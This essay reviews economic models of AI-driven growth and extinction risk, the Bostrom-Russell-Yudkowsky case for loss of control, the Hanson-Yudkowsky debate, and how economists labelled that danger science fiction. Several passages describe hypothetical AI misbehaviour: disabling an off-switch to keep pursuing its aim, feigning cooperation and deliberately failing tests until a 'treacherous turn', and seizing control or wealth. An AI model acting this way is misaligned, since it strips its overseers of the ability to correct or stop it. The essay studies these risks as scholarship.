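The technical condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor must be above one, meaning that when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by more than 1 percent. Most estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite are well below one, but they are based on past data, and AI might change the elasticity.

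Nordhaus reasoned that an approaching singularity should show up in economic statistics as accelerating productivity growth and a rising capital share of income. The capital share was rising slowly, but productivity growth was not accelerating, and most of his tests came out negative. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His results were reasonable evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about the next fifty, because the tests are designed to detect a change that builds up gradually. Trammell and Korinek add that steady growth is a pattern of industrial countries over about two centuries, whereas world growth has sped up considerably over the past five centuries. The tests also cannot show who would be in control, since a singularity would look the same in the statistics regardless.

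Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford examined what happens when machines do the research as well. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduced the idea of a self-improving machine to one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

Here A is the level of knowledge or machine capability, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^φ, so the path of growth depends on φ (phi). If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one come faster, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant. If φ is below zero, discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates, and the growth rate falls toward zero even though machines do all the work.

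Suppose capability starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 percent a year. Small differences in φ are then hard to see for the first few years and enormous after twenty:

| Value of φ | Capability after 10 years | After 18 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | infinite |
| 0 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4 |

Evidence on human research suggests that φ is low and may be negative, because innovation seems to be getting harder. Aghion and colleagues gave two possible reasons, which have different implications for AI. Scientists may have to learn ever more before they can contribute, which might not hold back a machine that can absorb far more than a person. Or people may have already found the easy ideas, in which case, they wrote, a machine would be better at searching but wouldn't change which ideas were left to find.

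Their other main objection is about bottlenecks. Suppose a product needs two tasks in fixed proportions, and each takes half of the economy's resources. If the first task becomes free, all the resources can move to the second, so output doubles. After that, growth depends entirely on improving the second task. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that spending shifts toward the industries that are hardest to improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth did not accelerate in response. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period and face physical limits. Even a superintelligence might be held back by tasks that the laws of physics make slow.

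The objection depends on how badly the economy needs each task. Aghion and colleagues showed that when tasks can partly replace one another, growth can become explosive even if machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research. But they also described a world in which machines speed up innovation so much that a new product is obsolete almost immediately. If some step of the research still needs people, nobody has a reason to pay for that step, and growth slows.

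These models also leave out loss of control. They represent superintelligence as a rapidly rising number that multiplies output, not as a system with its own aims that people might need to be able to stop.

### How much extinction risk is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones argued that the benefits and dangers of AI are likely to come together, because the AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous. He imagined a technology that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it but carries a fixed chance of causing human extinction each year, and he asked how long people should keep using it.

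Whether to run the AI depends on what a year of life is worth. American estimates put it at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, running the AI for another year brings an expected loss equal to 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so it is worth doing. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss rises to 12 percent, and people should never switch the AI on.

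As people grow richer, another year of life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. If the AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, they should stop running it when the value of a year of life has risen from six times annual consumption to ten times. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, ending with 55 times their initial consumption if they survive a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. They should then stop after four and a half years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent total chance of extinction.

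Jones then considered a single gamble, taken once, and calculated the highest chance of extinction that people should accept:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

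When risk aversion is barely above 1, infinite consumption justifies almost any gamble, but at 2 or 3 it justifies only a small one. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because their value does not shrink as people get richer. The table assumes that AI could raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Caring more about future generations can make people less cautious, since those generations would live longer too. When Jones gave the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI left the death rate alone, but rose from 30 to 91 percent if AI halved it.

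Jones called the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". He wanted to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, not to tell anyone whether to stop AI. His model represents loss of control only as this fixed probability of extinction. The machine in the model has no goals, and people can do nothing to make it safer. A future in which people are rich and long-lived but can no longer correct the machines that govern them counts as a complete success. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He noted that many people would consider the first much worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

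In 2025 Jones took up one of the omissions and asked how much to spend on making AI safer. This later model still treats extinction as a probability, but people can pay to reduce it. American estimates value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than twice a year's consumption. He concluded that, over a wide range of assumptions, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year would be justified even if people gave no weight to future generations.

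### Waiting to find out

In Jones's first model, waiting has no benefit. Daron Acemoglu, who had told readers in a 2021 column to stop worrying about superintelligence, studied the value of waiting with Todd Lensman, also at MIT, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). The paper begins with fears of misuse and even of an existential risk comparable to nuclear war. In their model, a new technology can spread through every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

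Society learns about the risk of a disaster by waiting to see whether one happens. Suppose people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if one is, it has about a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, they should put the probability that one is coming at about 27 percent, and after twenty years at about 12 percent. The best policy is therefore to start adoption in the sectors where harm would be smallest and speed it up as confidence grows.

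Acemoglu and Lensman found that when the possible damage is large, a technology that promises faster growth should generally be adopted more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. When growth is fast, most of the benefits also lie in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. Companies will usually move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. The two economists considered taxes set separately for each sector and, where these are impractical, a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses.

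The model gives disaster a fixed initial probability, but the harm comes from how people use the technology, with examples such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, rather than from loss of control. The model also assumes that people learn equally fast however widely they have adopted the technology. That may hold for some kinds of misuse, which a small trial can reveal, but it is harder to defend for a danger that appears only once machines run much of the economy.

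### Takeover as a separate event

Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business modeled loss of control directly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) splits the path to catastrophe into four uncertain events: transformative AI arrives; it takes over the important decisions; its goals conflict with human welfare from the start; or, if they do not, they come to conflict with it later, when nobody can correct them. If each event has a 50 percent chance once it becomes possible, the total chance of catastrophe is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner call their own values for the four probabilities rough guesses, but separating them shows that two people with the same overall estimate may disagree about where the danger lies.

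They also argued that the bottleneck objection is a reason to expect a takeover. If human work limits growth, so do human managers, politicians and generals, who decide far more slowly than machines. Explosive growth would require people to hand over those decisions too, and competition would push companies and governments to do so. In the model, growth can reach 30 percent a year after a takeover but stays at 1.75 percent without one.

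In Growiec and Prettner's main scenario, with risk aversion of 1.5, people should accept the gamble only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. With risk aversion of 1, they could accept a chance of about 45 percent. The low figure depends heavily on the choice to measure consumption against a bare minimum for survival. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent. There is still a case for caution, but the claim that AI has to be almost perfectly safe is not well supported.

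Growiec and Prettner also calculated what people should be willing to pay for safety. With risk aversion of 1, they should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Even so, in a world growing by 30 percent a year, the remaining eighth would match today's consumption within about seven years. The world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The calculation gives the value of removing the danger completely, not how much a given amount of research would reduce the risk, and nobody has good data on that.

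## The case that advanced AI could escape human control

Most of the economists who calculated a tolerable chance of extinction took the danger as given, while AI risk researchers tried to explain where it would come from. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compared people's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made a similar argument for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Neither argument requires machines to become conscious or to hate anyone.

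### From a badly chosen aim to loss of control

The argument starts from the claim that a machine's capability and its aims are independent, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, a superintelligent system could have the sole aim of calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky (2013) defended the thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by describing how to build a machine that pursues only paperclips. A programmer would take a program that can predict how many paperclips each available action would produce, then connect it to controls that carry out the action with the highest predicted number. Better predictions would make this machine better at producing paperclips but give it no reason to produce anything else.

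This shows that a highly intelligent machine could have a foolish aim, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom thought that without a special effort, the first superintelligence might well have such an aim, because simple aims are much easier to program than human welfare. His reasoning seemed more natural in 2014 than it does for systems trained on vast amounts of human writing, which learn a lot about what people value. But a system, like a swindler, can understand what people value without aiming for it.

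Bostrom's next claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different aims. A system is more likely to achieve almost any aim if it keeps running, keeps that aim unchanged, becomes more intelligent and gains resources. Even a system whose aim concerned only one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to build computers and defenses for it. It would have reason to act against people because they might interfere, and because they and the things they need to live are made of matter it could use. Bostrom allowed that a system might not gain enough from expanding to justify the effort if it faced equally powerful rivals or had no easy way to gain resources.

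The third difficulty is that people cannot easily write down what they want. Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts that do not reduce to one another, so no short instruction such as "make people happy" captures them. Bostrom imagined a system whose aim is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it answers questions well and earns money. Once it is capable enough, it switches to implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain, which works better. Russell compared the problem to that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food turned to gold too.

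Bostrom argued that testing a system before release might not reveal a bad aim, because a sufficiently intelligent system with a bad aim would have the same reason to behave well during the test as one with a good aim, since both need to pass. It might also fail some tests of ability on purpose, to avoid alarming its programmers. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system becomes strong enough to stop cooperating.

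In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom described how sensible people could miss the danger. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and accidents fall. After years of this, everyone has good statistical evidence that smarter AI is safer, and the people who predicted disaster have a long record of being wrong. The evidence is accurate, but it comes entirely from machines too weak to gain anything by deceiving their makers. The system in the electrode example need not have planned to betray anyone, because it behaved well until it discovered a better method.

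Instrumental convergence is the most important of these claims. If it is true, almost any mistake in a machine's aim gives the machine a reason to prevent its owner from correcting the mistake. Otherwise, the owner could switch the machine off and try again, and the mistake would only waste resources. The treacherous turn also depends on instrumental convergence, because a system that gained nothing by avoiding shutdown would have no motive to pretend to cooperate.

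AI experts are divided on this step. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About half agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35 percent agreed that people could always turn off AIs that behave badly. But 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so many of those who disagreed were probably not rejecting Bostrom's version of the argument. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

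### What the argument took from economics

The machine in this argument resembles the rational agent in economics textbooks. In expected utility theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a system scores 100 for finishing a task and zero otherwise, and there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it can disable the switch without losing points. Russell made the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

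Russell also used the theory to propose a remedy, which was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's behavior as evidence about it. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 2. If it lets the owner switch it off, and the owner does so only when the plan is harmful, the expected benefit is 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. This reason weakens if the owner often makes mistakes and disappears if the robot becomes certain that it is right, so the remedy also depends on getting the machine's uncertainty right.

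In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky applied the economics of investment to this idea. He thought the outcome depended on the returns a system gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called the problem microeconomics because it concerns a rational agent looking for the best return on its resources.

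Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, where the growth of the chain reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Suppose each improvement in an AI leads to a further improvement k times as large. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to a total gain approaching 2. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth further improvement is about 117 times the size of the first gain. He called the outcome "fizzle" when k is below one, "combustion" when it is barely above one, as in the ordinary economy, and "explosion" when it is well above one.

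The time between rounds also matters. The Chicago reactor of 1942 had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to shut it down. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If all had arrived without delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go through some rounds very quickly, because it could rewrite its own software or obtain more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

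Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so gains in intelligence had apparently not become drastically harder to find. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection works very differently from a team of engineers. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem. Growth economists later modeled much the same question mathematically.

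### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had already argued about this in late 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a second debate, held in 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in one machine's intelligence.

Hanson expected machines eventually to do most of the world's mental work and thought economic growth could become much faster than any on record. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of that size would mean a doubling about every two weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the whole economy would speed up together or one project could get far ahead of everyone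 else.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required one AI to become 10^20 times more capable within about a week, and he saw nothing in the history of growth to support it.

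Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of slower progress first, and that a two-year rise would be fast enough for his argument. He thought the history of growth was a poor guide because people had developed farming, writing and science without being able to redesign the human brain, whereas an AI could improve the machinery it ran on. His favorite evidence was the chimpanzee, whose brain has almost the same areas as a human one but differs enough that chimpanzees can't take part in the economy at all.

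In 2011 Hanson compared a mind to New York City. A planner could design better streets in an empty desert, but few people would move there, because a city's productivity comes from the people and businesses already in it. He thought a mind's power similarly came from the many things it knows, so a clever new design in somebody's basement would start hopelessly behind. Yudkowsky thought AI was probably about ten major insights away from matching the brain, and that a system with the right design could quickly gather the knowledge it needed.

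As of 2026, Hanson looks closer to the truth about who would build powerful AI. Large companies made the leading systems at enormous expense, using published research, a worldwide chip industry and text written by millions of people, and none has left the others far behind. But Yudkowsky was right that a general design could acquire knowledge very quickly. Hanson had cited Doug Lenat, an AI researcher whose project had people enter facts by hand, whereas modern systems learned from text with fairly simple general methods. AI also does a growing share of the work on improving AI, so the loop the two men argued about now exists, spread across rival companies. This doesn't settle their disagreement, because Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen once a system could sustain its own improvement.

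The speed of AI progress matters for control because Bostrom's argument relies on the first superintelligence gaining what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. This is probably the most disputed part of the case. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad granted, for the sake of argument, that machines could reach roughly human intelligence, but disputed how fast they would improve after that. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad answered with the growth economists' two objections, bottlenecks and the growing scarcity of good ideas. The number of new American drugs per billion dollars of research, for example, fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

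Thorstad also cited evidence that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. In the two games, players are rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Steady gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of winning, which makes the games weaker evidence than they seem. Still, neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky showed that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad was right to ask for that. Slower growth would give people more time to notice and correct a bad aim, but it would not make aims easier to specify or remove a system's reasons to avoid shutdown.

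### Why unemployment came second

Bostrom wrote that people would probably "only get one chance" with superintelligence, because an unfriendly system would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. People who lose their jobs, by contrast, can retrain, vote and receive support, and a government that chooses the wrong policy can try another. In expected utility terms, a small chance of a permanent loss can outweigh a certain but temporary one. A 1 percent chance of losing a thousand good years is as bad, on average, as the certain loss of ten, and Bostrom thought humanity's future could be far longer than a thousand years.

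The ranking does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and Bostrom said he could not predict when it would. Brundage (2015) objected in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that dismissive op-eds had missed this, since safety research could be worth doing even if the danger was decades away. But the ranking assumes that unemployment can be remedied. People whose labor nobody needs might lose the political influence they would use to demand a remedy, a possibility that later writers on gradual disempowerment took seriously. The ranking also gives great weight to small probabilities, which nobody knows how to estimate well.

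### Horses, house painters and a world of many AIs

Bostrom wrote about work in a chapter on what would happen if no single AI took over. It opens with a section called "Of horses and men". Carriages and plows made horses more useful for a long time, and then cars and tractors replaced horses. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about three million in 1960. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, demand held up when railroads took over some of the horses' work, because people found them other tasks, and collapsed only when engines could do nearly everything a horse could. In 1915, a sales booklet for tractors still said that farmers would always need some horses "to do the light jobs".

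According to the chapter summary in the reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom agreed with the pessimistic economists that machines able to do any human job would push wages down to the cost of running the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live. He made an exception for people whose customers prefer to hire a human, and *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) made the same exception. Risk researchers and economists were already in contact by then. In his acknowledgments, Bostrom thanked both Hanson and Carl Frey, who worked on the 47 percent estimate, for extensive discussions.

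Unlike horses, people could still live on their savings. But Bostrom expected machines to earn a higher return than people, because skilled investors do better than unskilled ones. Suppose people start with 99 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year while the machines' grows by 10 percent. After a century, people own about 49 percent. After two centuries they own less than 1 percent, although they are about 17,000 times richer than at the start. People would remain well off as long as property rights held. But Bostrom thought more efficient machines might find ways to take people's wealth, and that even if they didn't, population growth could reduce most people to a bare living.

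He noted that the gap in returns would close if people completely solved the problem of control, because anyone could then have a machine manage their savings at no cost and with no conflict of interest. In this part of the book, how well people live after they stop working depends on whether the machines do what they are told.

Russell's pages on employment are closer to ordinary labor economics. He asked how the number of house painters would change with the width of their brushes. With a brush as thin as a hair, painting a house would cost so much that nobody would hire a painter. Wider brushes make the work affordable, and employment rises. Once the brushes are so wide that a few painters can cover every house, employment falls. Russell thought that many kinds of work had reached the stage where better tools reduce employment, or soon would. He expected the remaining jobs to be mostly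 in personal services such as teaching, care and coaching, and wanted much more research into how to do them well. He discussed employment in a chapter on the misuse of AI, alongside surveillance and autonomous weapons, and turned to loss of control in the next chapter.

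## How economists came to call loss of control science fiction

Bostrom and Russell ranked loss of control above unemployment, but many people who wrote about economics did the opposite, and some called loss of control science fiction. They were responding to warnings from famous people. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced similar fears around the same time.

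Eleven pieces published between May 2015 and the end of 2023 show how the "science fiction" label spread. Each considers whether advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and each has an economist among its authors or comes from a magazine or think tank that covers economic policy. The list favors well-known pieces, so counts from it can't be generalized to the whole profession. It includes three research papers along with the journalism because it would otherwise have almost no economists who took the danger seriously.

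### The label in print

The two earliest pieces appeared in the same issue of The Economist, on 9 May 2015, and they disagree. The leading article, *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*, was the first piece on the list to use the phrase "science fiction". It concluded that, given who was voicing fears about AI and how much money was going into it, "just dismissing them as science fiction seems like self-deception". A longer briefing, *Rise of the machines*, accepted that an artificial brain is possible in principle, since nothing in neuroscience suggests that the brain is more than a machine. But it argued that current programs had no goals or motives, so readers should "ignore the threat of computers taking over the world" for now and check that computers were not about to take their jobs.

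The editors also thought that preparing for very capable AI would be easier than it seemed, because people had long lived with bureaucracies, markets and armies, which have superhuman abilities and interests of their own. In *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, Chace called this outlandish. Armies have often overthrown their own governments, so the comparison is less reassuring than the editors intended.

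The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants governments to promote new technology, was less divided. ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the notice for a June event, traced the popularity of the fears partly to films, including that summer's *Avengers* and *Terminator* releases. In December, ITIF (2015) nominated Musk, Gates and Hawking for its annual Luddite award and argued that anyone who expected such systems to take over the world misunderstood "what AI is and where it stands today". Lifeboat's *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), a blog post replying to ITIF, points out the irony of accusing Musk of endangering research on self-driving cars when his own company was testing them.

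ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, whose doctorate is in city and regional planning, made the case at greater length the following June. In *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) listed five myths about AI, the first being that it would destroy most jobs and the last that it would exterminate humanity. He regretted that the public was "even taking these sci-fi claims seriously" and wrote that people would be lucky if machines became smart enough to make them a sandwich. A few weeks later, in the HuffPost op-ed *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, he associated the first myth with Brynjolfsson and McAfee and the last with Bostrom. Atkinson thought both fears were symptoms of the same panic about technology, so he was not using the jobs debate to dismiss loss of control.

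*The Economist* returned to the subject that month with a special report on "the machinery question", an old name for the debate about machines and jobs. The accompanying editorial, The Economist's *March of the machines* (2016), mentioned fears of a "sci-fi conflict between people and machines" alongside worries about job losses. One article in the report, The Economist's *Frankenstein's paperclips* (2016), covered loss of control and gave several AI researchers' reasons for thinking the fear overblown. Some of them blamed the influence of science fiction, according to Aguilar (2016), who summarized the article in Spanish. The article then discussed face recognition, driverless cars and weapons. The magazine's editors also associated other fears of extinction with science fiction. When they criticized Musk's plan to settle Mars as insurance against disaster, they wrote that science-fiction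 fans had long known this sort of angst, according to Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*.

The most authoritative dismissal was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). It was published in September 2016 for Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, a long-running project to assess the effects of AI. Most of the 17 authors were computer scientists, and Brynjolfsson was among the others. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", contrary to the "more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. They wrote that no machine had lasting goals and intentions of its own or was likely to in the near future. They recommended more expertise in government and more research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society.

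Acemoglu's column in the *Washington Post* followed in 2021. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the economist and blogger Noah Smith published a cheerful essay, *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*. He denied that chatbots could end humanity and compared the fears with Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films.

| Date | Piece | View of the danger | Main ground for dismissal | What the writers turned to |
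|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | The Economist, editorial | Distant but worth planning for | None | How to prepare |
| May 2015 | *Rise of the machines* | Safe to ignore for now | Too far off | White-collar jobs |
| December 2015 | ITIF | A misunderstanding of AI | Too far off | Products such as IBM's Watson |
| June 2016 | Atkinson | "Sci-fi claims" | Too far off | Public support for AI research |
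| June 2016 | The Economist, special report | Overblown | Too far off | Face recognition, driverless cars, weapons |
| September 2016 | Stone and colleagues | Not imminent | Too far off | Fairness, privacy, security |
| 2017 | Korinek and Stiglitz | Possible | None | Competition for land and energy |
| July 2021 | Acemoglu | A worry to drop | Distraction; too far off | Jobs, surveillance, democracy |
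| March 2023 | Smith | Impossible for chatbots | No mechanism; too far off | Safer control of weapons |
| 2023 | Jones | A risk to weigh | None | How much risk to accept |
| 2023 | Acemoglu and Lensman | Possible, through misuse | None | Slower adoption |

All seven dismissals relied at least partly on the claim that loss of control was far off. Acemoglu also co-wrote one of the pieces that took catastrophe seriously, though only catastrophe caused by misuse. His 2021 column never uses the words "science fiction".

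### A label borrowed from AI researchers

The writers on economics took much of this from people who built AI. Three of the seven dismissals involved Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT. *Rise of the machines* cited him on the confusion around the word "intelligence". Atkinson quoted him on how people overestimate machines and thanked him for his input. Brooks was also an author of the AI100 report. The dismissals were therefore less independent than a reader in 2016 might have assumed.

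*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker in November 2015, observed that people who saw no problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and later joined the AI100 panel, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Another researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Aguilar credits that comparison to Andrew Ng, who was then at the Chinese internet company Baidu and whom *The Economist* also consulted.

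Risk researchers also used the phrase, but as a question, when they held a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" at their January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. The nine panelists included Musk, Russell and Bostrom, but no economists. Economists borrowed from disaster films to describe unemployment. Autor and Salomons, for example, called their study of 19 countries "Robocalypse Now".

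Readers may have met the idea of losing control of AI in science fiction, but that is no reason to think it false. The case for dismissing the idea depends on economists' reasons for calling it science fiction.

### Too far off

The claim that loss of control is far off is a real argument, because later events can test it. Some of the judgments behind it turned out to be wrong. Acemoglu wrote in 2021 that AI was still not very good at facial recognition, language comprehension or problem-solving. His claim about faces was already out of date. Aguilar describes a chart in the 2016 special report that put human accuracy at 97.64 percent and showed five programs doing better, the best at 99.77 percent. Recognizing faces in test photographs is easier than recognizing them in a crowded street, but Acemoglu did not draw that distinction. His claim about language stopped being true in less than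 two years.

The AI100 panel made a narrower claim, that AI was not an imminent threat. According to a 2016 news article reposted by gotcha!, Russell agreed but questioned whether the panel's report was too rosy. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the report's stronger claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible, and said that some AI researchers found this too pessimistic.

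Even if loss of control is far off, it does not follow that people can safely wait. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made a similar argument before any of the eleven pieces were published. It cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to match a typical person in most professions sometime this century but thought it very difficult to predict when.

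Work on controlling such machines should start earlier if their arrival date is uncertain than if it is known to be distant. Suppose they could arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, with every year equally likely, and learning to control them takes 20 years. If the work starts today, there is a 25 percent chance that the machines arrive before it is finished. If it starts in ten years, the chance is 50 percent. A distant expected date justifies waiting only if we know roughly how long the work will take and are confident that the machines will not come early.

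Two of the pieces also contain arguments that do not depend on the date. An intelligence explosion would require each version of an AI to build the next one faster. The researchers in *Frankenstein's paperclips* thought this unlikely, because most computing problems take much longer to solve as they grow. The same doubt about returns divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, and it is a serious objection to a sudden takeover. The researchers' other points were weaker. Ng said that intelligence is different from consciousness, and Francesca Rossi of IBM said that machines will not "one day wake up and change their minds". Both statements may be true, but neither Bostrom nor Russell had claimed otherwise.

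Atkinson argued that the market would keep machines as intelligent as people under control because, as with any other product, nobody would build them unless they were "largely safe" and worth the cost. That would require builders to know in advance whether a machine is safe, which Bostrom's treacherous turn puts in doubt, and to bear the losses if they are wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman later assumed that companies would bear only part of those losses.

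### No mechanism, no model, no data

Smith's 2023 essay is the most carefully argued of the dismissals. He listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, among them nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots, and asked how a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cause each one. He argued that nobody would let a chatbot decide whether to launch missiles, that robots do not act on paragraphs of text, and that a terrorist could already find weapon recipes with a search engine. If a chatbot could talk someone into releasing a plague, he reasoned, a cult or a despot would eventually release one anyway. Smith accepted that AGI might kill everyone if it ever existed, but he did not think LLMs were AGI or clearly a step toward it.

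A reader commented under the essay that people working on AI safety worried about LLMs as a milestone on the way to something more powerful, and that almost none of them expected the current models to destroy the world. The objection was fair, because Smith's argument depended on the models continuing to do nothing but talk.

In December 2025, Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, was still "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Two months later, Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, wrote that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands. When readers asked what had changed, Smith (2026), in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, first blamed a bad mood over his pet rabbit's illness, then explained what he had missed. Code is a language, so a model that can write text can learn to write programs and run them without a person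 at each step. If AI writes all the software in tractors and harvesters, it could stop them, and people would begin to starve within weeks. Smith thought he should have seen this in 2023, because it resembles the plot of E. M. Forster's 1909 science fiction story "The Machine Stops".

Smith now worries most about a terrorist using AI to design a hundred lethal viruses and hack into laboratories to produce them. He still thinks an army of robots is highly unlikely in the near future. He has moved only part of the way toward Bostrom's position, because he expects catastrophe mainly from misuse. But he also expects "brute economic forces" to remove people from any process where keeping them costs more than it is worth, which is close to Growiec and Prettner's account of how a takeover would begin.

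Smith's argument that no mechanism exists depended on a list of possible mechanisms, and that list held up for about three years. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of how the danger would arise.

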